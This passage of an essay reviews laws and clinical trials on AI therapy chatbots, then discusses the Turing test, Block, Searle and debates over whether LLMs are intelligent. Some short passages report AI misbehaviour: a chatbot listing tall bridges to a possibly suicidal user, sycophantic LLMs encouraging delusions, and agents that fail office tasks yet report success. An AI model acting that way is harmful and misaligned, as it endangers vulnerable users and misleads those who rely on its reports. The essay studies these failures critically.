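| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of professional mental health care | July 2025 |
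| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots must disclose the AI before first use, after a gap of more than seven days and whenever a user asks | May 2025 |
| New York | Operators of AI companions must disclose the AI at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | November 2025 |
| California | Operators of companion chatbots must disclose the AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | January 2026 |

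Illinois bans companies from offering AI therapy, even to clients who know it's an AI and want it. The law exempts peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so the ban depends partly on how a company describes its product. California also forbids developers from suggesting that an AI holds a health professional's licence.

A secret AI counsellor would therefore be illegal in all these places. The rules could also give clients more reason to believe a human counsellor who says "I am a real person", if chatbots reliably admit to being AI when asked, as Utah requires. That works only if companies obey the law, and a client on WhatsApp may not know where the company is based.

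Disclosure doesn't guarantee that clients notice, either. A sentence on a sign-up screen may satisfy a rule that requires a single disclosure, but a client in distress may skip it or have forgotten it six months later. New York's repeated reminders deal with this better, though a reminder that interrupts a painful story could do some harm.

The rules are less clear about human counsellors who send replies drafted by AI. The European duty to inform people covers systems that interact with them directly, and here the client deals with a person. Illinois lets professionals use AI for some supporting work if they remain responsible for it, and requires written consent when they use it in recorded or transcribed sessions. Yet in Rubin and colleagues' experiments, people felt less supported when they merely suspected that AI had helped with a reply, so many clients would probably want to know about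 this kind of help too.

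## Do AI counsellors help people as much as human ones?

Clients who know that their counsellor is an AI may still choose it if it helps them. To judge whether it does, researchers ask experts how good the sessions are, ask clients about the therapeutic alliance (the bond with the counsellor and agreement on goals), and measure whether clients get better. AI counsellors have impressed experts and formed strong alliances with clients, but there is much less evidence on how well those clients recover compared with people in individual therapy.

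### How good are the sessions?

Many of these studies use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps a client notice unhelpful thoughts and habits and practise changing them. CBT has a fairly fixed structure, so experts can score a session on a standard form, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale.

In one early comparison, 75 mental health professionals and trainees rated a human therapist above ChatGPT-3.5 on this scale, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025). Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that the therapist was a psychiatrist experienced in CBT. But the raters read only one session from each, so the comparison can show only that one session was better than the other, no matter how many raters agree. ChatGPT-3.5 was also already an old model.

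PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes research that found a smaller gap. A chatbot scored 38.1 points for CBT skill, while human practitioners in earlier studies averaged 40.3. When the researchers used only the six most rigorous of those studies, the difference was no longer significant. The chatbot's skill varied a lot between sessions, which surprised the researchers.

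In March 2026 the company Limbic published a trial in which AI outperformed human therapists. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) report in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* that 227 people took part in live text sessions with a plain LLM, the same LLM with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial* explains that the software checks the client's messages for emotions and signs of danger, guides the session through the stages of CBT and revises the LLM's draft before the client sees it.

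Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who had written them. The LLMs with Limbic's software scored 43 per cent higher on the CBT scale than those without it. They also beat the therapists on everything the clinicians assessed, including empathy and avoidance of harm. The LLMs were versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, so newer models might do better.

The comparison included only six human therapists and 26 of their sessions. Rollwage and colleagues report that 74.3 per cent of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10 per cent of human sessions, but that top 10 per cent is only two or three sessions. The therapists also had to type, although most therapists are used to seeing and hearing their clients. Sessions score higher on the scale if they follow CBT closely, which Limbic designed its software to do.

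Limbic has a commercial interest in the result. It is funded by venture capital, and it says its intake chatbot has helped more than 400,000 patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to enter care. Blind ratings make it harder for this interest to affect the scores, but they don't prevent a company from choosing a comparison that suits its product.

A counsellor can also get high ratings without understanding what is wrong with the client. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on psychiatric assessment, in which a doctor interviews a patient, requests examinations, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. The researchers built simulated patients from 1,193 anonymised medical records, so they could check each doctor's findings against the record.

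Across five such measures, eight human experts averaged 87 per cent and GPT-5.5 averaged 52 per cent. Much of this gap comes from choosing examinations, which most counsellors never do. In the interviews, which are closer to counselling, the experts uncovered 82 per cent of the relevant information and GPT-5.5 uncovered 69 per cent.

Most of the LLMs scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy, which an AI evaluator trained on clinicians' judgements rated from 1 to 5. The experts averaged only 1.22, perhaps because they saw little point in comforting a simulated patient. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, had the highest empathy score, 2.16, but scored only 3 per cent for identifying the patient's disorder.

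One exchange shows that an AI model can respond with more empathy than another but understand the patient less. A simulated patient mentioned feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds. Qwen3-14B, a small model, replied that this sounded frightening and invited the patient to go on. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like someone whispering in the patient's ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B scored 4 out of 5 for empathy and uncovered 7.5 per cent of the relevant information, while GPT-5.5 scored 1 out of 5 and uncovered 90 per cent.

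Even ratings of diagnostic reasoning were a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was right. The evaluator gave the model QwQ-32B 3.14 out of 5 for rigour and the experts 2.54, but QwQ-32B scored 26 per cent for identifying disorders and the experts 83 per cent.

### How strong is the alliance?

In human therapy, clients who report a stronger alliance tend to recover better. Limbic's participants reported alliances with its AI that were statistically indistinguishable from those with the therapists. That doesn't mean the alliances were equally strong, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Suppose 100 people rated the AI and 26 rated a therapist, and the two averages came out the same. The margin of error, in standard deviations, would be

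1.96 × √(1/26 + 1/100) ≈ 0.43

The therapists' true average could then be up to 0.43 standard deviations higher than the AI's. With a gap that large, a random client of a therapist would report a stronger alliance than a random client of the AI about 62 per cent of the time. The margin of error is probably wider than this, because the six therapists may not be typical of their profession.

Participants' ratings could also have depended on whether they thought a person or an AI was replying. The company calls the trial double-blind, but its summary doesn't include what participants believed. People tend to rate the same words lower when they think an AI wrote them, so if participants thought the AI was a person, they might have rated it lower had they known.

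According to Dartmouth College's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, users of the college's therapy chatbot, Therabot, often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. They knew they were talking to software but still reported an alliance similar to the one patients report with human therapists. Those patients were in other studies, though, and may have had different problems and expectations.

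It is also unclear whether a strong alliance with an AI helps clients recover. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, studied Israeli students who used an AI agent called Kai. Those who felt a stronger alliance used Kai more and improved more. The alliance may have helped them, or feeling better may have led them to think more highly of Kai.

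In *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, Kabrel (2025) points out that therapy depends on more than empathy and affirmation. Clients also get angry with their therapists or feel misunderstood, and working through this can help them grow. A chatbot that never disagrees might get excellent alliance scores because it avoids such conflicts, but its clients would miss the chance to learn from them.

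### Do clients get better?

The Therabot trial, published in 2025, measured symptoms as well as alliance. According to The Mental Elf, the researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The chatbot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it after that.

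After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety. In the eating disorder group, concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19 per cent. The senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, called the results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy.

A trial that compares a chatbot only with a waitlist can't establish that it helps people as much as a human counsellor. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would improve without treatment. Suppose a chatbot's users go from 20 points on a depression scale to 10, while people on the waitlist go from 20 to 14. The chatbot is responsible for at most 4 of the 10 points of improvement. Suppose that in another trial, a therapist's clients also go from 20 to 10, but people on the waitlist only go from 20 to 18. Symptoms halved in both treated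 groups, but the therapist's clients improved by 8 points more than the waitlist, twice the difference in the chatbot trial.

A waitlist can also exaggerate a treatment's benefit. People who know they have received nothing may be disappointed, or put off looking for other help until the trial ends. But a waitlist is a suitable comparison for people who have no access to a therapist. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A chatbot that is better than nothing would help many of these patients, even if a therapist would help them more.

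The trial of Kai included human-led treatment as well as a waitlist. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, report on 977 distressed students whom they randomly assigned to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Some students began the trial at or above the clinical cutoff for a condition, and the table shows the share of them who were below it at the end:

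| Condition | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 56.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Depression | 46.5% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
| Post-traumatic stress | 58.3% | 53.2% | 54.3% |

The average changes in anxiety were small. On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by 1.2 points in each of the other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The shares of students who got below the cutoff can look more dramatic than the averages because a student who goes from 10 points to 9 crosses it. It is also odd that only 7 per cent of the anxious students on the waitlist got below the cutoff, when 54 per cent of those with post-traumatic stress did.

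Three months later, Kai still led in recovery from anxiety, but its lead in recovery from depression was no longer significant. By then, about 36 per cent of the students had stopped answering the questionnaires.

Group therapy is also quite different from individual therapy. Members share the therapist's attention and may not want to discuss everything in front of other students. The groups met at a fixed time each week, while Kai was available at any hour, and users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with it. For anxiety, group therapy did no better than the waitlist. Kai's better results than group therapy are therefore weak evidence that it would match a good individual therapist.

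Some other trials found little or no benefit. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, gave an app called Wysa to NHS patients in London who had been referred for therapy. Depression scores fell by about 2.6 points out of 27, whether or not patients had the app. The trial ran in 2022 and 2023, and Wysa relied on prepared content, so the result may not apply to today's LLMs.

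The trial doesn't show that Wysa was useless, either. The researchers had planned for 480 patients, but only 76 joined and 46 finished. The results are consistent with anything from Wysa lowering scores by 2.8 points to raising them by 3.4. The researchers had counted a 2-point difference as clinically meaningful, so they could not rule out a meaningful benefit or a meaningful harm.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 147 adults. Some used a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, some talked to ChatGPT about their problems, and the rest did neither. Both chatbots reduced depression on one questionnaire, by almost half a standard deviation compared with no treatment. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire. ChatMind was no better than ChatGPT, which then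 ran on GPT-4o, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference.

This contrasts with Limbic's trial, in which specialised software greatly improved the experts' ratings. Perhaps Limbic's software is better than ChatMind, or perhaps experts notice improvements that make little difference to clients. Limbic also analysed conversations from 8,920 users outside the trial. About 52 per cent of users who had the most contact with the software's clinical reasoning recovered, compared with 33 per cent of those who had less. But these users were not randomly assigned, and more motivated people may have both used the software more and recovered more often. Some users were also seeing a human therapist.

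A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials, which helps when each is small. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened 3,294 records on chatbots for university students but could pool only three comparisons for depression and four for anxiety, including the trial of Kai. Chatbots reduced symptoms by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with a waitlist or other minimal support, so a random user would have milder symptoms than a random non-user about 62 per cent of the time. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

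They also pooled two trials that compared the chatbots MYLO and ELIZA, and found no reliable difference. MYLO, the newer program, follows rules to help people work through problems. ELIZA is a simple program from the 1960s. The trials were too small to show that the two are equally good. Still, they raise the possibility that some of a chatbot's benefit comes from putting a problem into words, whatever the program replies.

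### When AI counsellors fail

An AI counsellor could help most people and still be dangerous for a few. Quartz (2026) describes a test in which a user told a chatbot about losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. The chatbot listed some. Most human counsellors would notice that the person might be thinking of suicide and ask about it.

Jared Moore and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLMs sometimes encouraged delusional thinking and expressed stigma towards people with certain mental health conditions. A client who believes her neighbours are poisoning her, for example, needs a counsellor who takes her fear seriously without agreeing with the belief. Kabrel attributes such failures partly to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is a particular problem in CBT, which relies heavily on questioning the client's beliefs.

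The trials provide little evidence about how often such failures happen, because they mostly left out the people at greatest risk. Meinert and colleagues excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and Kuta excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment.

People also supervised some of the chatbots. Software flagged worrying messages from Kai's users for licensed clinicians to review, and Therabot's researchers stood ready to intervene. These chatbots' results therefore come from AI with human backup, and a company that copied Therabot without its staff could not expect the same results. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

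Even a trial with no serious harm can't show that a chatbot is safe. If each user has a probability *p* of coming to serious harm, the chance that none of *n* users does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that would still produce a harmless trial at least 5 per cent of the time is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 106 users, as in the Therabot trial, the limit is nearly 3 per cent. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would seriously harm almost 3,000 of them. To bring the limit below one in a thousand, researchers would need to study about 3,000 users and find no serious harm to any of them.

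Human counsellors also miss warning signs and make harmful mistakes, so AI and human counsellors should be compared by how often each fails. Some AI failures may become rarer as models improve. But someone who is thinking about suicide can't predict from a chatbot's average performance how it will respond to them. In 2025 the American Psychological Association asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots marketed as therapists, arguing that they mislead users about their expertise.

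### What kind of trial would settle the matter?

Kabrel argues that researchers need to compare AI directly with human psychotherapy, ideally in a non-inferiority trial. Such a trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance. The margin is the largest loss of benefit they would accept in return for advantages such as lower cost.

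Suppose they measure depression on the 27-point scale from the Wysa trial and set the margin at 1 point. Let *D* be the average improvement of the therapists' clients minus that of the AI's clients. The AI passes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for *D* lies below 1:

| Estimate of *D* | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | The AI is non-inferior |
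| 0.2 | −2.0 to 2.4 | Inconclusive |
| 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.5 | The AI is worse by more than the margin |

An ordinary trial would report "no significant difference" in both of the first two rows. But in the second, the AI's clients might have improved by 2.4 points less than the therapists' clients, which would matter to most of them.

What a finding of non-inferiority means depends largely on the margin. If therapy beats a waitlist by 3 points and the margin is also 3, an AI that helps no more than a waitlist could be declared non-inferior. The margin therefore has to be well below the benefit of therapy, and below any difference that clients would care about. Since Meinert and colleagues counted a 2-point difference as meaningful, a margin of 1 point seems reasonable, though the trial would need more than a thousand participants.

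The human therapy also has to work in the trial. If the therapists are poor or the clients rarely attend, both groups may do equally badly, and the AI will appear as effective as the therapists. A waitlist group would reveal this, as it did for anxiety in the trial of Kai. Dropouts cause a similar problem, because clients who quit after one session have received little of either treatment. If many clients in both groups quit early, the two treatments will look more alike than they are. Researchers should therefore also compare the clients who completed their treatment, though these clients may not be typical.

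The trial would need dozens of therapists rather than six, so that the result didn't depend on a few individuals. They should work as they normally do, in person or by video, because most clients wouldn't otherwise get a therapist who can only type. The clients should come from ordinary clinics and include people with severe or multiple problems. Otherwise, a finding that the AI matched the therapists would apply only to the milder cases that most trials have studied.

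Researchers also have to decide what to tell the clients. Huang, Wu and Yang compared AI and human CBT for anxious young adults over four weeks, and told the clients in the human group that they were talking to an AI. Both groups therefore had the same expectations, so any difference between them should come from the counselling itself. But this removes whatever benefit people get from knowing that a person is listening. A health service that has to disclose its AI would learn more from a trial in which clients know whether their counsellor is an AI or a person.

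Trials of chatbots have mostly lasted a few weeks, and Kabrel recommends following clients for at least 6 to 12 months to see whether they relapse. Some benefits of therapy, such as forming close friendships or coming to terms with the past, take even longer to appear. A longer trial could also detect harms that develop slowly. The loneliest students in the trial of Kai wrote to it about twice as much as the least lonely ones, and their anxiety improved more. A follow-up a year later could show whether they had gained the confidence to make friends or were talking to Kai instead.

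The longer a trial takes, though, the older its AI will be when the results appear. ChatGPT now uses models several generations newer than GPT-4o, which Kuta's participants used in early 2025. Therapists change much more slowly, so a result about them stays useful for longer. Researchers could let the developer update the AI during the trial and test the service as a whole, but they would then find it harder to tell which version had helped or harmed someone. A health service would also need to keep monitoring its clients after each update, to check whether the newer model was better at counselling or only better at agreeing with them.

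## Does passing for human show that a machine is intelligent?

A trial can show whether an AI counsellor's clients recover, but not whether it understands them. The Turing test may seem to show this, because people judge whether someone understands them mostly by how that person talks.

### Turing's argument from behaviour

Turing was replying to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had done so. Turing pointed out that, taken strictly, this standard would leave each of us sure only of our own mind, because nobody can feel another person's thoughts. We avoid this by following what he called a "polite convention that everyone thinks". We apply the convention to people because of how they behave, so it would be inconsistent to refuse it to a machine that behaves the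 same way.

A machine would need more than a few fluent sentences to pass Turing's test. He compared it to an oral exam, which shows whether a student has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick.

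Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from people that it would lose the imitation game, so losing doesn't prove that a machine can't think. He also accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery to answer his question. If his argument works, it shows that a machine thinks but leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

### A machine that looks up its answers

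In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could pass the Turing test without thinking. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

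This machine could answer anything a judge might type in an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their brains worked quite differently from ours, but he denies that looking up stored replies is a way of thinking.

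The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's talk contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could handle if it filled the universe. He assumed that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information a second, so a list that covers *t* seconds of talk needs about 2^(16.7*t*) entries. With room for *N* bits, the longest possible conversation is

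*t* = log₂(*N*) / 16.7

Shieber generously allowed one bit for every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any particle. This makes *N* about 5 × 10¹⁸³ and *t* about 37 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the machine, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, the limit would be less than six seconds.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute anyone who *defines* intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, but it matters much less to someone who treats conversation as evidence about real machines, which can't work by looking up every reply. Shieber had earlier proposed a definition that rules out Block's machine: an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the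 conversation. Block objects that this standard is no longer purely behavioural, since it refers to what happens inside the machine. That seems a small concession, because under the laws of physics any machine that can talk sensibly for an hour on any subject must meet the condition.

But ruling out one unintelligent method doesn't rule out all of them. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and so produces whatever the philosopher would type. He thinks it would only be calculating paths, not doing philosophy. That conclusion is harder to accept, because such a computer would count as intelligent under Chalmers's argument from brain emulation.

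### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but has a book of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions, in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that are answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't know that they are answers. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. The rules can be any program, so the room, unlike Block's machine, doesn't depend on an impossibly long list.

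According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He would know that an English story about a hamburger was about a hamburger, but in Chinese he would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

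This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no program he runs in his head can understand it either. But if someone asks in Chinese whether he likes hamburgers, the program's output might be "I'm a vegetarian," even though the man eats hamburgers every day. The Chinese answers express tastes and knowledge that aren't his, so his ignorance of Chinese may not settle what the system understands.

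Memorising the program is also stranger than it sounds. Suppose it is an LLM with 100 billion adjustable numbers, and each word takes one multiplication and one addition per number. At one step a second, without sleep, the man would need over 6,000 years to produce one word. Our sense that nothing in the room understands comes from picturing a man with a rule book, so it may not be reliable for a process on this scale.

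None of this shows that the system understands. Searle objects that the only reason to think it does is that its answers are correct, when the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough to show understanding.

Searle also replies to Turing's point about other people. He says he is asking what we credit others with when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepts that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would reasonably assume it had a mind until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. So both men treat behaviour as evidence, but Searle thinks it no longer counts once we know about the program. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but denies that running a program is ever enough for thought.

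Both examples are meant to show that a machine could behave intelligently without thinking or understanding. The man in the room, for instance, could reliably answer an office's Chinese letters without understanding them.

### What do judges really test?

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing that anything that passed the test would be intelligent, but he thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass. He describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a machine can certainly fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail this test. French argues that the Turing test is likewise a test of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general.

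His proposed questions draw on associations that people pick up without noticing. The judge would ask both players to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, and dry leaves as a hiding place. Many people remember hiding in piles of leaves as children, though no definition of leaves mentions it. The judge would put the same questions to a group of people the day before, then pick as the human the player whose answers were closer to the group's average.

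Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body can answer such questions using statistics from a large collection of text. LLMs have since made this reply look much stronger. They have never hidden in leaves, but they have learned from what many people wrote about it. Some judges in Jones and Bergen's tests could ask about human experience, such as what warmth feels like, yet judges still took GPT-4.5 for the human in most of its games. But those judges hadn't questioned a group of people beforehand, and detection software could still identify most of the AI conversations. French may have been right that a machine's different history leaves traces, but wrong to expect an ordinary judge to identify the machine from them.

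Ordinary judges mostly made small talk and based their verdicts on style, so how often a system passes for human is a poor measure of its intelligence. A brilliant system that wrote like a legal textbook would fail. GPT-4.5 passed about twice as often with a persona as without one, although the model was the same.

Block had made a similar complaint about ELIZA, finding it absurd that whether a machine thinks should depend on how easily people are fooled. ELIZA picks out keywords and has a stock response for each. If someone mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him. It also has the advantage of playing a psychiatrist, who can keep asking questions without revealing any knowledge of the world. A counselling session may therefore be one of the easiest places for a machine to seem to understand.

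A conversation can be much better evidence if the judge chooses the questions well. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random to estimate how much of a dartboard is red. Suppose a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions, and a judge picks *k* of them at random. The chance that it answers more than three quarters of them correctly is less than

e^(−*k*/16)

For 100 questions, that is about 0.2 per cent, so a machine that did this well could almost certainly answer at least half of all questions. But the calculation works only if the judge samples from the whole range, because 100 questions about weekend plans would show only that the machine can talk about weekend plans.

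### The argument over today's models

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, draw on a much wider range of evidence than a chat. Johnson, who describes their work for the University of California, reports that they consider three levels of performance. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The next is expert work, such as winning Olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. They say the leading LLMs have reached both. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

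1. A system has general intelligence if its mental abilities are broad and deep enough, by the standard we apply to individual people.
2. We infer general intelligence in people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way.
3. Current LLMs perform well across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.
4. The best explanation is that they have general intelligence.

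*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes several replies to objections to the idea that LLMs are intelligent. One reply is that a system needs no goals of its own, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Another is that a system doesn't need to move, since Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his being able to. A third is that an LLM's inventions don't disqualify it, because people also have false memories and assert them confidently.

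Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reach the opposite conclusion:

1. General intelligence is flexible, reliable competence in new and varied situations, including the pursuit of goals without help.
2. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models to do well on them.
3. Very different processes can produce the same answers, so matching people's answers doesn't show that a system has people's abilities.
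4. In realistic settings, LLMs are unreliable and depend heavily on people to set up and correct their work.
5. LLMs' performance therefore doesn't show that they have general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject Chen and colleagues' first premise because they think it defines AGI more weakly than the original definition did. They reject the second because they think the process behind an answer matters, and they would accept the third only for performance on tests. Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence requires independent goals, which is part of their critics' first premise. They could accept that different processes produce the same answers, but they don't think a machine's process has to resemble ours. They would answer the point about unreliability by saying that people are unreliable too.

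In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from a machine's behaviour as we would from a person's. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people by inference to the best explanation, which should take into account everything we know. A glance is normally enough to tell that the fruit in a shop is real, but not once we know that somebody has been making convincing imitations. Developers train LLMs to produce the kind of text that people write, so human-sounding text from an LLM is weaker evidence of a mind than the same text from a person.

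We can compare the two explanations, intelligence and clever imitation, by how likely the observed behaviour would be under each. If an intelligent system would make pleasant small talk 95 per cent of the time and an imitator 90 per cent, small talk multiplies the odds of intelligence over imitation by only about 1.06. If an intelligent system has a 5 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem and an imitator has a 0.01 per cent chance, a solution multiplies those odds by 500. Producing an answer that nobody has written down is therefore much better evidence of intelligence than small talk, even though both are only behaviour.

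By this measure, Chen and colleagues' case has become stronger since February. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's earlier proofs as rapid recombination of known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but the Navier–Stokes problem was well known. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games also counts against the claim that LLMs can't cope with anything new. But agents still fail many office tasks and then report success, which supports the complaint that they are unreliable. All this evidence comes from behaviour, so much of the dispute is about which tasks to test and how consistently a system must succeed.

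They may also be closer to Turing on inner processes than they seem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLMs and people judged how reliable news sources were, often reaching the same verdicts by different criteria. When the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers. The difference in process showed up in behaviour once someone looked beyond the final verdict. A long and varied oral exam might reveal many such differences, but it could not reveal one that never affects what a system does. Whether a system feels anything might be a difference of that kind.

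### What a client needs from a counsellor

Someone can use a machine successfully without knowing whether it thinks. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, gives the example of computer code, which either runs or doesn't. He contrasts this with consoling a lonely person. He argues that a machine can supply the language but not the presence, and that someone may feel comforted by it while becoming more isolated.

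Counselling involves both kinds of need. A man who has panic attacks on buses needs a counsellor to ask the right questions, suggest exercises that are neither too easy nor too frightening, remember last week's attempt and notice if he is in danger. If an AI does all this reliably, he can ride the bus again whether or not it understands him, even if the AI is Block's machine. How the AI produces its replies matters to him mainly because it helps predict what the AI will do in situations nobody has tested. He can learn very little about that from the AI passing for human for five minutes.

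A widow may want someone to know what her husband was like. The right words can make her feel understood, though the experiments with labels suggest that this feeling also depends on who she thinks wrote them. But she is only understood if someone or something understands her, and if Searle is right, no chatbot can do that just by running a program, however well it writes about her husband.

If Chen and colleagues are right, a chatbot might understand a client in one sense, by grasping how the facts of her life fit together. That could be enough if she wants an intelligent opinion on whether to sell the house. It wouldn't show that the chatbot was sorry for her or cared what happened to her, because their argument is about intelligence, not feeling. A human counsellor may not care either, but is capable of caring.

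Clients also need a person or an organisation that a court can hold responsible for serious mistakes, but this doesn't have to be the human or machine that writes the replies.

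## Could people recognise ability greater than their own?

A Turing test can't show that a machine is better than people. A perfect imitation would be expected to win 50 per cent of the time, and a higher win rate, like GPT-4.5's, means only that judges found the machine more typically human than the real humans. A system that spoke forty languages would have to hide most of them to pass. A judge could learn only that the system chats at least as well as the sort of person it is imitating.

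People have to look at results to recognise ability greater than their own. They can often judge work they couldn't have done themselves, because checking an answer may be far easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 do. Whether people could recognise an AI that exceeds them therefore depends largely on how easily they can check its work.

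### Games, proofs and forecasts

Greater ability is easiest to recognise in chess and Go, where the rules decide who has won. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and in the second game it made a move that a professional commentator first took for a mistake. It won that game, and the match 4–1. A later version played leading professionals online, winning 60 games and losing none. Someone who has never played Go can conclude from that record that the program was better than its opponents, even with no idea why the strange move was good. A player who was only their equal would win 60 games in a row about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

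In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof that few people could have found, like the recent AI proofs about fluid flow. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by permitted rules, which takes no insight. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

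Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, but then everyone's can be scored in the same way. The forecasting site Metaculus uses these scores to compare professional forecasters with bots, which are programs that use LLMs to read the news and estimate probabilities. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered 10 professionals and 173 bots in overlapping tournaments, and compared the professionals with the ten best bots on 99 shared questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, and each group's forecast combined those of its members.

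The comparison uses the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

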